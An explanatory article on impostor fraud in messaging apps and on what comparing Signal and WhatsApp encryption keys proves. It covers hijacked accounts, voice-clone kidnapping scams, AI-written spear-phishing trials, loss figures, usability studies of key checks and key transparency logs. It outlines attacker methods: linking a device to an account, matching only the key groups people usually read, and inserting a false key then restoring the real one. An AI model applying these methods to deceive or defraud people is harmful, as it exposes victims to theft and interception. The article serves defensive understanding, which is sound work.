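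A linked device can send messages as well as receive them, so this is also situation (b). The attacker can watch how the victim writes to a sister and then write to her in the same thread. The sister would see nothing wrong if she compared encryption keys, because the linked device uses the account's real key. The attacker would also know any code word the siblings agreed on in that chat after the attacker linked the device.

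None of these cases is a man-in-the-middle attack, situation (c). Getting one person to scan a code is much easier than taking control of a messaging company's server.

### A daughter's voice

One morning in May, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played a recording of what sounded like her daughter, terrified, saying she loved her mother and was sorry, and then cut it off.

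The man told Del Mastro not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and ordered her out of the house. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He finally said her daughter would be at a grocery store. Arshad reports that when Del Mastro couldn't find her there, she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

This is situation (a), with an imitated voice in place of an imitated writing style. The impostor never claimed that the number belonged to the daughter. A mother knows her child's voice very well, but the recording gave her very little to judge. It contained only a few frightened phrases, people sound different when they panic, and she couldn't ask a recording any questions.

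The security company McAfee says three seconds of speech are enough to make a voice clone with an 85 per cent match to the speaker. Arshad treats the recording as a clone, though the police were still investigating. Before voice cloning was available, phone fraudsters faked kidnappings with an accomplice's screams, so they don't always need a convincing recording.

Calling the daughter settled the matter at once. Her mother could in principle have done so at any time during those five hours, but the caller's orders were meant to prevent it. A person may not be able to use a check that requires calm and a free phone during a call like this. Someone else in the room could have phoned the daughter, which is presumably why the caller wanted to know whether the mother was alone.

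### What the loss figures leave out

Two US agencies publish the main official figures. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counts complaints about online crime, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, counts reports of fraud. The FBI calls it business email compromise when criminals use hacked or imitated email accounts to get payments by fraud, as in the Ohio case.

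The FBI also counted AI-related complaints in its report for 2025 (PPC Land, *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*). The FTC figures below come from Agostino's *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (2026) and Southern Maryland Chronicle's *FTC Reports $3.5 Billion Lost to Imposter Scams in 2025* (2026). The last row is an estimate from a survey of 5,173 US adults by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance.

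| Losses in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| FBI: business email compromise | $3 billion |
| FBI: business email compromise, complaint mentions AI | $30 million |
| FBI: government impersonation | $798 million |
| FBI: all complaints that mention AI | $893 million |
| FTC: all impostor scams | $3.5 billion |
| FTC: impostors posing as businesses | $1 billion |
| FTC: impostors posing as government | $920 million |
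| FTC: all fraud | about $16 billion |
| Gallup: all scams | about $68 billion |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. Gallup's estimate is more than four times the FTC's total, mainly because many victims never report what happened. Most of the people who reported an impostor to the FTC had lost nothing.

Most of these impostors weren't posing as anyone the victim knew. Subtracting fake businesses and fake officials from the FTC's impostor total leaves about $1.6 billion, and even that includes losses to impostors who weren't posing as relatives or colleagues. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* gives both "your grandson" and "the new love of your life" as examples of impostors, and the new love is an invented person rather than someone the victim already knew.

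The AI figures are even harder to interpret because FBI analysts marked a complaint as involving AI only when the person filing it said so. By that measure, AI played a part in about one per cent of business email losses. But a victim who mistook a cloned voice for the real one, or a chatbot's email for a colleague's, may never learn that AI was involved and so can't report it.

The New York indictment suggests how much the count could miss. If the allegations are true, one group took more than four times as much money in 20 months as was reported lost in all the AI-related business email complaints of 2025. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and some of the victims were abroad. Gallup's survey found AI or a deepfake in 12 per cent of the scams that people described, but that figure also depends on victims noticing the AI.

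None of the totals records why the victim believed the message, so they can't show how much money people lose by trusting a familiar writing style. A fraud that worked because the email sounded like the finance director counts the same as one that worked because an invoice was due.

### How much AI adds

Some evidence suggests that AI has changed little. The text about the rent resembles a fraud that spread before ChatGPT existed, in which strangers wrote "Hi Mum" to thousands of numbers and claimed to have a new phone. Australia's consumer regulator counted more than 1,150 victims in the first seven months of 2022, with losses of A$2.6 million. The senders didn't know the families and relied on some recipients having a child who might have broken a phone.

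Video calls weren't safe before deepfakes. In 2015 and 2016, fraudsters posed as France's defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, one of them wearing a silicone mask, and took more than €50 million. Brinsa makes a similar point about the New York indictment, arguing that the alleged fraud was convincing mostly because of what surrounded the cloned voice, such as the nondisclosure agreement, the real lawyers' names and the script.

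Total losses to business email fraud also show no obvious effect of AI imitation. The FBI recorded about $2.7 billion of these losses in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and $3 billion in 2025, an increase of roughly 11 per cent, which is not far from inflation. In the FTC's figures, losses to government impostors rose by about six per cent in 2025, while losses to all fraud rose by about 25 per cent. Companies may have improved their payment checks while the attacks improved, which would hide some effect of AI.

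The opposing view is mainly about how much work an impostor has to do. One who knows the family nickname, the rent and the bad landlord will do better than one who writes "Hi Mum", but finding these things out takes time. It was always worth a fraudster's time to study a finance director who can wire millions, but rarely worth it to study a woman who might lend her sister £400.

An attempt makes money on average when

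*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the target pays, *L* is the amount and *c* is the cost of the attempt. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 500 people pays £400 in response to a well-researched text. Each text then brings in 80 pence on average. If a person needs half an hour to research each target, at a cost of £5, the fraud loses money. If a model can do it for five pence, the fraud makes 75 pence a text. The model doesn't have to write better than a human fraudster for this to work, only about as well.

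In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested an AI system that automatically searched the web for information about each target and wrote a tailored email. They divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked a link. Generic phishing emails got 12 per cent of recipients to click, compared with 54 per cent for emails by human experts, 54 per cent for the system's emails, and 56 per cent for AI emails that a human had checked.

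The large gap is between generic and personalized emails, so the trial is better evidence for the effect of personalization than for the effect of AI itself. AI made it possible to personalize emails without an expert's labour. The groups were too small for the trial to detect a modest difference between the experts and the AI.

In 2025, Heiding and the news agency Reuters sent phishing emails written by chatbots to 108 older volunteers in California, and about 11 per cent clicked. That trial had no human-written emails for comparison. Neither trial tested messages that claimed to come from a friend or relative, and clicking a link is a much smaller step than sending money.

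Voice cloning is also easy. Arshad cites a 2025 Consumer Reports assessment of six cloning products. Four let researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio, and the only safeguard was a checkbox confirming that the user had the right to do so.

The two views are partly about different victims. Companies with millions to steal were worth a fraudster's time before AI, and the loss figures show little sign that they have become much easier to rob. AI may still have weakened one of their defences, since an employee with doubts could once listen for whether the caller sounded like the boss. The prediction about ordinary families is based on small trials and arithmetic, and the official totals are not detailed enough to test it.

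AI imitation is most plausible for hijacked accounts. A model searching the public web probably wouldn't find the sister's nickname or her two kisses, but they are in her message history, along with the equivalents for everyone else she writes to. A criminal wouldn't read ten years of family chat to steal £400, but a model could read it in minutes and then write to each of her contacts in the tone she uses with them. None of the cases above worked that way. Fine-tuning a small model is so cheap that cost is unlikely to be what stops criminals from doing this.

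## What does comparing encryption keys prove, and do people do it?

None of those impostors had to tamper with encryption keys. Signal and WhatsApp let people check for such tampering, which is the man-in-the-middle attack of situation (c). Each person in a chat opens a screen that shows a 60-digit number. If the numbers match, nobody has substituted their own key. Researchers call this check an authentication ceremony. A match is very strong evidence against that attack, but almost no evidence of who is typing. Most people in laboratory studies couldn't complete the check until someone told them what to look for, and few people seem to do it in ordinary life.

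### How the phones compute the number

Signal calls the number a safety number, and WhatsApp calls it a security code. Both apps compute it from the two people's public keys and account identifiers, using a hash function. A hash function turns any data into a fixed-length string. The same data always produce the same string, and a tiny change produces a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to find data that produce a string chosen in advance.

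WhatsApp (2024) lists the steps in its security white paper. The woman's phone makes her sister's half of the number like this:

1. It puts the public keys of all the sister's devices in a fixed order and joins them together.
2. It hashes them with the sister's user identifier, repeating the hash 5,200 times.
3. It keeps the first 30 bytes of the result and splits them into six groups of five bytes.
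4. It reads each group as one large number and keeps the last five digits.

If a group comes to 734,512,908,866, for example, the phone keeps the last five digits, 08866. Six groups give 30 digits. The phone makes another 30 digits from the woman's own keys and identifier, then joins the two halves. The sister's phone does the same calculation with the keys it holds, so the results agree only if both phones hold the same keys.

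Signal's method is nearly the same. *Safety number updates*, by Signal developer moxie0 (2016), explains that Signal sorts the two halves so that they appear in the same order on both phones. Signal used phone numbers as the identifiers in 2016, but its desktop app's code now uses an internal account identifier.

The repeated hashing makes forgery slower. A phone does the calculation once, so 5,200 hashes take it very little time. An attacker who wants a false key that produces the sister's exact 30 digits would have to try about 10³⁰ keys, with 5,200 hashes for each. At a trillion hashes a second, that would take more than a hundred trillion years.

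### How people compare the numbers

When two people are in the same room, one can scan a QR code on the other's screen, and the app shows a green tick if the codes match. If they are apart, they can read the digits out over the phone or send them by text or email. Signal's *What is a safety number?* then tells users to tap "Mark as verified", which puts a tick beside the contact's name only on the user's own phone.

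The woman and her sister have to compare the digits outside the chat. An attacker who can alter messages in the chat could replace the sister's number with the one shown on the woman's phone, so that the two seem to match.

Reading out 60 digits is tedious, so people take shortcuts. Joe (2017) told a cryptography mailing list about overhearing a group of friends who were trying Signal for the first time and decided not to read out the whole number. *Question regarding Whatsapp/Signal Safety Numbers*, an earlier message in the same discussion, points out that comparing only part of the number can miss an attack. Suppose an attacker has given the woman's phone a false key for her sister, but the sister's phone still has the woman's real key. The woman's half of the number will match, and only the sister's half will differ. If they stop halfway, they may compare only the matching half and miss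 the false key.

Comparing even a few groups from the right half gives some protection. A false key chosen at random has a one in 100,000 chance of matching any given group. But an attacker who knows which groups people usually read can search for a key that matches those. Matching two groups takes about 10¹⁰ tries, or less than a minute at a trillion hashes a second, so an attacker could fairly easily prepare for the woman checking only the first and last groups of her sister's half.

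### What a match rules out

If there is a man in the middle, the woman's phone has the wrong key for her sister, so the two phones compute different numbers. If the sisters compare the numbers by a route the attacker doesn't control and they match, nobody is in the middle of that chat.

Signal's help page is a little confusing about whether comparing keys proves identity. It warns that the check "does not verify anyone's identity", but later says that users with identical numbers can be sure they are communicating with the right person. Both statements can be true if the user already knows who is doing the comparing. For example, when two sisters scan each other's codes in person, they know each other by sight, and the scan shows only that their phones have each other's keys.

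The table applies this to the four situations. Situation (b) has two rows because an impostor can take over an account in more than one way.

| Situation | Do the numbers match? | What the woman learns |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Impostor writes from a new number | Yes, if she compares with whoever is using that number | Nothing about who it is |
| (b) Impostor uses her sister's own phone | Yes | Nothing about who is typing |
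| (b) Impostor registers her sister's account on another phone | Yes, with the impostor's phone, but the number has changed | That her sister's key is new |
| (c) Man in the middle | No | That somebody may have swapped the keys |
| (d) Her sister uses a chatbot | Yes | Nothing about who chose the words |

In (a), the impostor has a real account with a real key, and can read the correct safety number off the screen. The comparison helps only if the woman can reach her sister some other way, perhaps on a landline, and get her to read out the number from her new phone. Once she has reached her sister, though, she could ask whether she needs £400 and wouldn't need to compare numbers.

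A Signal user who changes phone number keeps the same key and the same encrypted session (Yen, 2026, *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*). So if your sister moved her account to a new number, her messages should still appear in the old chat. A new chat from an unknown number could be from a stranger, or from your sister if she lost her phone and had to set up a new account.

In (b), a thief who picks up the sister's unlocked phone also has her key. The numbers would match whether she or the thief held the phone, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the woman's odds don't change.

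Comparing keys may not reveal a device that an intruder has linked to the account. On Signal, linking a laptop leaves the safety number unchanged, as in the hijackings of Signal accounts. WhatsApp gives each device its own key and uses all of them to calculate the code, so linking a laptop changes it. But the code changes on both phones, because the sister's account has authorized the laptop, so a comparison would presumably still succeed. Notebookcheck (2026) makes the same point about WhatsApp's encryption notice, which describes the encryption and not who else is reading. It recommends checking the list of linked devices now and then and logging out any unfamiliar ones.

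Fischer, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Encrypt It Really, Really Hardcore*, list other ways to access someone's messages, including malware on the phone, an unprotected backup and a flaw in the app. Comparing keys detects none of these. The researchers also note that there is no public evidence that WhatsApp has ever attempted a man-in-the-middle attack on its users. Comparing keys would not have prevented any of the frauds or hijackings described earlier.

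### When a key changes

A safety number can change without an attack, usually because a contact has a new phone or has reinstalled the app. Signal's help page says these don't always change it, though. If the woman has never marked her sister as verified, Signal puts a notice in the chat and lets her keep sending messages. If she has, Signal makes her approve the change before she can send another message.

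Signal used to require users to approve every key change. In 2016, moxie0 wrote that users had asked to be told about changes without necessarily having to stop for them, and Signal introduced the notices in response. The notices are less disruptive but easier to ignore.

A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. According to WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption*, the user may have scanned the code for a different contact, or the contact may have recently changed phones or linked a device. WhatsApp suggests sending a new message and scanning again. Signal had a similar problem when people posted their key fingerprints online and forgot to update them after getting a new phone. Contacts who checked against the old fingerprint thought at first that someone was intercepting their messages, and eventually decided that fingerprints were unreliable.

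The notice can still give some warning of an account takeover. An impostor who registers the sister's account on another phone normally creates a new key, so the woman sees the notice. But the impostor can then claim to have a new phone, which is the same explanation her sister would give if she had really changed phones.

The notice is more worrying if a request for money follows it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sister gets a new key once every three years for innocent reasons, and that the chance of someone hijacking her account in any year is one in 1,000. The odds that a notice is innocent are then about 333 to 1, so a notice on its own is probably nothing to worry about. Now suppose that a message asking for money arrives the same day, and that this happens after one in 500 innocent changes and half of all hijackings. The likelihood ratio is 0.002 / 0.5, or 0.004, so the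 odds that the change is innocent fall to about 1.3 to 1, which is a good reason to phone her.

### People who never find the check

Research on whether people can use these checks began with PGP, an email encryption program whose users had to manage their own keys. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar showed that people had trouble using it despite its developers' considerable effort to make it usable. PGP's enthusiasts had hoped that people would publish their keys and sign one another's to vouch for them, but according to moxie0, this never really worked.

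Messaging apps avoid most of these difficulties by handling keys automatically. They leave only the comparison to the user, and they don't make it prominent. In *Is that you, Alice?* (2017), Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues asked pairs of friends to pass a credit card number from one to the other using WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. The researchers told each pair to make sure they were really talking to their friend and that nobody else could read the messages, and said the app should have ways to help.

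Twelve pairs received only general information about threats. They found and completed the key comparison in 14 per cent of attempts, and all the successes came from two pairs. One of these pairs had noticed the option in Viber by chance and then looked for something similar in the other apps.

The other pairs tried to recognize each other by listening for a familiar voice, making video calls or asking questions that only the friend could answer. One pair, which later found the key comparison too, began by speaking Korean on an ordinary phone call. These are sensible ways to find out whether a stranger is posing as a friend, but they don't detect a man in the middle, because the friend really is at the other end and will answer correctly while the attacker reads the messages.

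Another 24 pairs first saw a few slides explaining that a hacker could intercept messages, that the apps give each person a key, and that both friends needed to see the same one. The slides didn't show where to find the key. These pairs succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts (96 per cent for Viber, 79 per cent for WhatsApp and 63 per cent for Messenger). Vaziripour and colleagues report that Herzberg and Leibowitz had found something similar with 39 people of varied backgrounds. Most failed at first, but about three-quarters succeeded after further instruction.

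Most of Vaziripour and colleagues' participants were students, and none was over 34, so success rates may be lower in the general population. The slides also told people in advance that there was something to find, which no app did at the time.

In a follow-up study, *Action Needed!* (2018), Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues added prompts to Signal, simplified the comparison, and tested the new design on 30 pairs of people who received no training. About 90 per cent found and completed the comparison with the new design, compared with about 30 per cent using the ordinary version, and they were faster. But many were still unsure what the comparison was for, and someone who doesn't know that may not know what to do when it fails.

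A later redesign of Signal's warnings was meant to explain the comparison better. It raised the share of participants who understood the purpose of comparing keys from 16 to 50 per cent, and the share who knew what a match meant from 27 to 56 per cent. Each point was still unclear to about half of the participants.

### People who start but don't finish properly

The pairs who had seen the slides took an average of 3.2 minutes to find the comparison and another 7.8 minutes to complete it. That total of 11 minutes is a long time to spend on a safety check before sending one message. Participants complained about the length of the number, and some took shortcuts.

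The 79 per cent success rate includes comparisons that wouldn't have stopped an attacker. Vaziripour and colleagues counted a pair as successful if they compared keys in any way. Seven of the 24 pairs on WhatsApp and ten on Messenger sent the key as text through the app they were supposed to be checking, and others used the same apps' video or voice.

At most 44 of the 72 attempts (61 per cent) used a method that Vaziripour and colleagues classed as secure. More than half of those, 23, were on Viber. Viber didn't show users the key until they had started a call within the app, so they couldn't send it as text. This probably explains much of Viber's high success rate.

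Viber's calls were a better safeguard in 2017 than they are now. An attacker who controlled the company's servers might have been able to get between the callers too, but would then have had to imitate each friend's voice reading out the wrong digits, which voice cloning now makes much easier. Without the Viber calls, the secure comparisons come to at most 21 of 72. An ordinary phone call to a number the caller already knows doesn't pass through the messaging company's servers, so the same attacker would also have to compromise the phone network.

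People can do better at checking keys when the task is more familiar. Vaziripour and colleagues describe an experiment by Assal and others in which 20 participants tried three ways of checking a key in ChatSecure, another encrypted messenger. Comparing fingerprints worked for 20 per cent of them, scanning a QR code for 30 per cent, and typing a secret that both people knew for 85 per cent. The study was small and tested one app, so the low rate for QR codes may have more to do with ChatSecure than with scanning.

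### People who accept a number that is wrong

Nobody attacked the participants in Vaziripour and colleagues' study, so their keys always matched. Researchers have to swap the keys to find out whether people notice a mismatch.

In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (2016), Schröder, Huber and colleagues gave 28 computer science students in Vienna a phone with Signal installed and had them chat with "Bob", a member of the research team. Partway through, the researchers started a man-in-the-middle attack. The students' next message failed to send, and Signal displayed an error saying that Bob's key had changed. The instructions asked the students to verify Bob's identity and told them they could ask him into the room.

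Every student saw the error, but only seven compared the keys correctly. Thirteen asked Bob to come into the room. Four accepted the new key without reading the explanation, and eight never reached the page that showed the keys. That page had no instructions, and one student who found it asked, "ok, those are keys, but what am I gonna do with them?"

Of the 21 who failed, 13 believed they had succeeded. Six of them thought accepting the new key counted as verification. Four had met Bob or asked him questions, much as the pairs in Vaziripour and colleagues' study later did with their friends. These 13 were arguably worse off than if they had never tried, because they now had a reason to trust a chat the attacker could read.

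Some students compared the keys correctly but misunderstood the result. Of the seven who compared them correctly, three suspected some kind of attack, but three others thought the app was malfunctioning. Five of the eight who knew they hadn't verified Bob, or weren't sure whether they had, correctly suspected a man in the middle.

The students saw two long strings of letters and digits, one for each person, and had to work out which to compare with what. Signal replaced these with the single safety number later in 2016, partly because users in its own studies had been confused in the same way. The new design makes comparing simpler, but it doesn't help users interpret a mismatch.

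People can also overlook a mismatch in front of them. In *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023) showed 162 participants pairs of numbers in the format that Signal and WhatsApp use. Each participant saw numbers of only one length, which was 20, 40 or the full 60 digits. Of the 20 pairs each person judged, 12 were identical, four were completely different and four differed in only one group of five digits. The team put that group just after the middle, where earlier research suggested that people pay least attention.

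Participants seldom rejected identical numbers, whatever the length. They accepted different numbers, a security-critical error, significantly more often when the numbers were longer. They spent more time comparing long numbers than short ones only when the two numbers were very similar. Turner and colleagues conclude that safety numbers provide considerably less security than people usually assume.

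That conclusion applies to an attacker who can produce a near-match, which means matching five of the six groups in the sister's half. This takes about 10²⁵ tries, or more than 1.6 billion years at a trillion hashes a second. That is 100,000 times less work than matching all six groups, but still not feasible for someone trying to get £400 from a relative. An ordinary false key would differ in nearly every group. But Turner and colleagues' participants knew that some pairs would be wrong, whereas someone who has compared safety numbers only with friends may never have seen a mismatch and may not look as hard.

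Comparing keys is harder at a distance than side by side. *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?* (Häring, Grohs and colleagues, 2024) summarizes research by Shirvanian and others, who found that people made mistakes mainly because they had to remember digits while switching between two apps on one phone. Scanning a QR code avoids this problem, but only if both people are in the same place.

Researchers have also tried replacing the digits. Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues tested six written formats on 1,047 people in *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*. Participants were more likely to detect an attack when the app showed the key as sentences than when it used digits or a mix of letters and digits, though they trusted the sentences less. Tan and others tested eight formats and found that the attacker's success rate ranged from 6 to 72 per cent depending on the format.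 Signal kept digits because they work in every language it supports, whereas many of its users would find a list of English words hard to compare.

A phone can compare safety numbers even when the two people are apart. Alatawi and Saxena (2024), in *Automating Key Fingerprint Comparisons in Secure Mobile Messaging Apps*, modified Signal so that one person sends the safety number by SMS and also speaks it, or has the phone speak it, during a call. The other person's phone reads the SMS, transcribes the speech and compares both with its own number. In their tests, the modified app never accepted a wrong number or rejected a right one. This would prevent the errors that Turner and colleagues measured, but someone still has to start the check.

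### Checking through a social media account

Because people naturally try to recognize their friends, some researchers have designed a check called social authentication that lets them do so. The sister logs in to a social media account that the woman already knows, and the sister's messaging app uses that account to publish her key. The woman's app compares the published key with the one it holds. The woman only has to decide whether the profile belongs to her sister.

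Häring and colleagues report that Vaziripour and others tested this in 2019 with 21 pairs of participants. Setup took about two and a half minutes, and checking a contact took 34 seconds on average. Participants found it the easiest of three methods but trusted it less than meeting in person or making a phone call. Some worried about fake profiles. The experiment didn't include any attacks.

Häring and colleagues added the attacks. They used a version called SOAP, which doesn't require anyone to publish a key. The contact logs in to an account at a company such as Microsoft, and the company signs a statement that includes the account's name and a scrambled form of the chat's safety number. The contact forwards the statement, and the user's app checks that the number in it matches the chat's. The user then decides whether the account belongs to the right person.

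Participants played whistleblowers in an authoritarian country who had to contact journalists through Signal, sometimes facing an impostor or a man in the middle. They could use SOAP, a QR code or the safety number. In a pilot study, the government caught three of nine participants because of SOAP. After the team improved the interface, only one of 18 behaved insecurely because of SOAP, but six failed to detect a man in the middle for other reasons.

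These numbers are too small to compare the methods precisely. The participants were also checking journalists they didn't know, and a woman would probably find it easier to recognize her sister's account than a stranger's. Social authentication makes the key numbers easier to handle, but it depends on recognizing the account, which brings back the problems of (a) and (b) on another website. An impostor who has copied her sister's photos into a new profile, or taken over her real one, could pass the check with a valid signature.

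### How many people ever compare keys

The laboratory studies can't show how often people compare keys in ordinary life, because they asked participants to do it. Häring and colleagues say few users carry out the check, and Fischer and colleagues describe such checks as unknown to most users or unusable for them. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are talking to* says of comparing safety numbers, "Almost nobody did that". None of these sources gives a figure, and neither do Signal's and WhatsApp's guides to the check.

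The nearest thing to a count comes from SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, which asks users to check a key fingerprint the first time they connect to one. According to Turner and colleagues, the security researcher Peter Gutmann asked two large organizations with several thousand computer-literate users whether anyone had ever checked an SSH fingerprint through a separate channel. The staff couldn't remember or find a record of a single case. Those users knew far more about computers than most people on WhatsApp do, but they were connecting to a computer rather than to someone they knew.

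The researcher Matthias Fassl tried to compare keys thoroughly, spending several months working through his messenger contacts to find out who still lacked a green tick. According to Innovations Report's *On the difficulties of performing authentication ceremonies*, he found the planning hardest, because he had to meet each person and find a way to bring the subject up. This was one man's experience, but he understood the purpose of the check and had a professional reason to finish.

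Meta, which owns WhatsApp, doesn't seem to expect most people to compare keys manually. When it announced software that checks keys automatically, it described manual comparison as a feature for its "most security conscious users" and conceded that double-checking a long code is "cumbersome" (Meta, 2023).

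## Can software check the keys so that users need not?

Software can now do most of the work of comparing keys through key transparency, in which a messaging company records its users' public keys in a log that outsiders can audit. If someone who controls the company's server gives the woman a false key for her sister, that key passes the software's check only if it is in the log, where her sister's phone can find it. This can expose a man in the middle without anyone reading out 60 digits, though sometimes only days later. The check gives no evidence of who is using the account.

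Signal introduced its version, automatic key verification, on 11 August 2026. Yen, the engineer who announced it, writes that the system as a whole gives the same assurance as comparing safety numbers by hand. A single check gives less assurance, because the log may contain a false key that nobody has noticed yet.

### How the log works

Signal's server adds an entry to the log when someone registers, changes their number or username, or re-creates their account. Yen compares the log to a ledger in which a clerk writes with a permanent marker and can't tear out pages.

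In the software, a hash tree (or Merkle tree) does the job of the permanent marker. The server hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process until one hash is left, called the tree head. Changing any entry, however old, changes the tree head. A phone that has kept a previous tree head can therefore detect whether the server has altered the earlier record.

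A phone can also confirm that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. The server sends the entry along with the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The phone hashes the entry, hashes the result together with each neighbouring hash in turn, and compares the final hash with the tree head. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below it, so a log of a billion entries has about 30 levels, and the proof needs only about 30 hashes. A similar proof shows that a new version of the log only adds entries to the end of the old one.

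The log is in time order, which makes it hard to find one person in it. *Key Transparency* (McMillion, 2023), an early draft of the kind of protocol that Signal later adapted, solves this by adding an index called a prefix tree. A search takes the person's identifier, written as ones and zeros, and starts at the top of the tree, going left for each zero and right for each one until it reaches that person's record. The record includes the number of times the person's entry has changed. For every new log entry, the server makes a new version of the index and stores that version's tree head in the log, so the log's tree head can be used to check every version of the index too.

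Suppose the log has 16 entries and the sister joined at entry 11. The woman's phone first checks the eighth edition of the index, which doesn't list her sister, so her sister joined later. The twelfth edition lists her, the tenth doesn't and the eleventh does, so her key is in entry 11. The search takes four lookups because each one halves the remaining entries and 16 is 2⁴. A billion is slightly less than 2³⁰, so a log of a billion entries needs at most about 30 lookups.

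The sister's phone follows the same path when it checks her own entry, so it examines the entries that the woman's phone relies on and can ignore the rest. If every search began at the exact middle of the log, the two phones could check different entries, because the middle moves as the log grows. McMillion's draft uses fixed starting points instead. For a person who first appears at entry 10 in a log of 60, the search begins at entry 31 rather than at the midpoint, 35, and later searches still check entry 31 as new entries are added.

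### What the auditors see and sign

The woman's phone can use these proofs to check that a key is in a log with a particular tree head, but not that her sister's phone has the same tree head. A dishonest server could keep two logs, one with a false key to show the woman and one with the real key to show her sister. Each log would pass its own checks. Researchers call this a split view.

Auditors prevent this by following the log as it grows. They check that each new version keeps all the old entries and that the index has changed only where it should, and then they sign the tree head. An auditor signs only one version of each stage of the log, so the server can't get two versions signed.

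Yen names two outside auditors, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits. According to Trail of Bits, Signal's app currently requires three signatures, the third from an auditor that Signal runs itself. That auditor adds little protection against an intruder inside Signal. But because the app requires all three signatures, a split view could last only if each outside auditor cooperated or lost control of its signing keys. Trail of Bits wrote its auditing software from scratch, so one bug is less likely to affect every auditor.

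Auditors usually work in the background, because the log would slow down if it had to wait for them. Their signatures may therefore lag behind the log, up to a limit that each service sets (McMillion, 2026, *Key Transparency Architecture*). Signal's app accepts a version of the log only if all the auditors have endorsed the history it belongs to within the last seven days. A malicious server could therefore maintain a split view for up to a week before phones began to show warnings.

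The phones also keep evidence. A phone that has accepted a false version of the log will reject any later version inconsistent with it, so the server can't quietly move the phone back to the true log. Once someone detects the split, the phone's records can prove that the server misbehaved. If the woman lost or reset her phone during that week, she could lose this evidence.

The auditors don't need to know whose keys they are checking. Signal uses a verifiable random function to turn each phone number or username into a random-looking string. Only the holder of a secret key can compute the string, but it comes with a proof that the holder computed it correctly. Ordinary hashing wouldn't hide phone numbers, because there are few enough that an auditor could hash them all and look for matches. Signal hides the data stored under each identifier with a keyed hash, which also requires a secret.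 According to McMillion's 2026 draft, auditors of such systems still learn how many changes there have been, in what order and roughly when. They can't tell a new account from a changed key, and the company can add fake entries to disguise how fast it is growing.

### One false key, inserted and then removed

Auditors can't tell whether a key is genuine, because a false key for the sister looks the same to them as a new key created when she changes phones. Only the sisters and their phones can detect the false key.

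Suppose an intruder controls Signal's server and adds a false key for the sister on Monday. The auditors sign the new version of the log because it follows all the rules. On Tuesday, the woman opens her sister's profile, taps "View Safety Number" and then "Verify automatically". Her phone finds that the key it received from the server is also in the log and shows a green tick with the words "Encryption verified". The tick is wrong, and comparing safety numbers by hand would have revealed the attack that day.

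If the false key is still there when the sister's phone next checks her entry, the phone will find a key it never made. The sister will then see a warning that automatic key verification "is currently unavailable for your device". This wording is mild for a possible interception, and the same message can appear for harmless reasons, so she could easily mistake it for a malfunction, as some of the students in Vienna did with mismatched keys. She would have to take the warning seriously enough to contact the woman through a second channel.

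The intruder may be quicker than the sister's phone. On Wednesday, before its next check, the intruder adds another entry that restores the real key. The false entry is still in the log, because nobody can delete it, but the most recent key is now correct. Yen gives this trick as the reason that the sister's checks aren't enough and the woman has to keep checking too. (In McMillion's 2023 design, the index would also show two changes that the sister never made, so a phone that kept count could notice them.)

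The woman's phone used the false key on Tuesday. If she checks again on Friday, the phone will find a different key in the log. It can't determine whether the earlier key was false or her sister got a new phone, which is a far more common explanation. The woman has to ask her sister, again through a second channel, whether she changed phones that week. If her sister didn't, the earlier key was false, and the intruder may have read or altered anything sent with it.

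In Signal, the sister's phone checks the sister's own entry automatically, but the woman has to start each check of that entry herself. If she checks only on Tuesday, she gets a false tick and never finds out. The older safety number notices may help her. In an existing chat, she should get one notice when the false key arrives and another when the real key returns, though she has probably learned to ignore such notices.

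Because the system detects attacks after they happen, it protects people partly by deterring attackers. *DKVE* (Song and Kwon, 2026) assumes that the company running the server has a reputation to protect and will avoid attacks that are likely to be exposed. That assumption is reasonable for Signal or WhatsApp, but an outsider who has broken into the server and needs only one afternoon's messages may not care if the attack is discovered the following week.

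### How the idea reached messaging apps

The idea came from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove they are genuine. Google launched the first such log in 2013. CONIKS, a 2015 research design, did the same for people's encryption keys, according to *Auditing Key Transparency*, a talk by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, engineers from Cloudflare and WhatsApp. To catch split views, CONIKS had phones and outside auditors compare tree heads with one another.

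CONIKS was expensive to run because its storage grew with every new edition of the directory. Two later designs, SEEMless (2019) and Parakeet (2023), needed more storage only when keys changed. Song and Kwon estimate that these designs would still need about 27 terabytes for a billion users, and that a newer one, OPTIKS, would need half that. A big company would have little trouble storing 27 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard disks, but answering queries quickly requires faster and more expensive storage.

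In 2023, WhatsApp became the first messaging service to use key transparency, and Apple followed later that year. There is still no common standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, has a working group on the subject, but the draft *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026) was still under revision in November 2026.

### WhatsApp, Apple and Google

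The big messaging services differ in how much key checking they leave to the user. Google Messages has a key checker, but it doesn't use a transparency log.

| Service | What runs by default | What the user must do | What appears if something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Checks of the user's own entry | Tap "Verify automatically" for each contact | A notice that verification is unavailable |
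| WhatsApp | A key directory covering all users | Open the contact's security code page | A result showing that the connection may not be secure |
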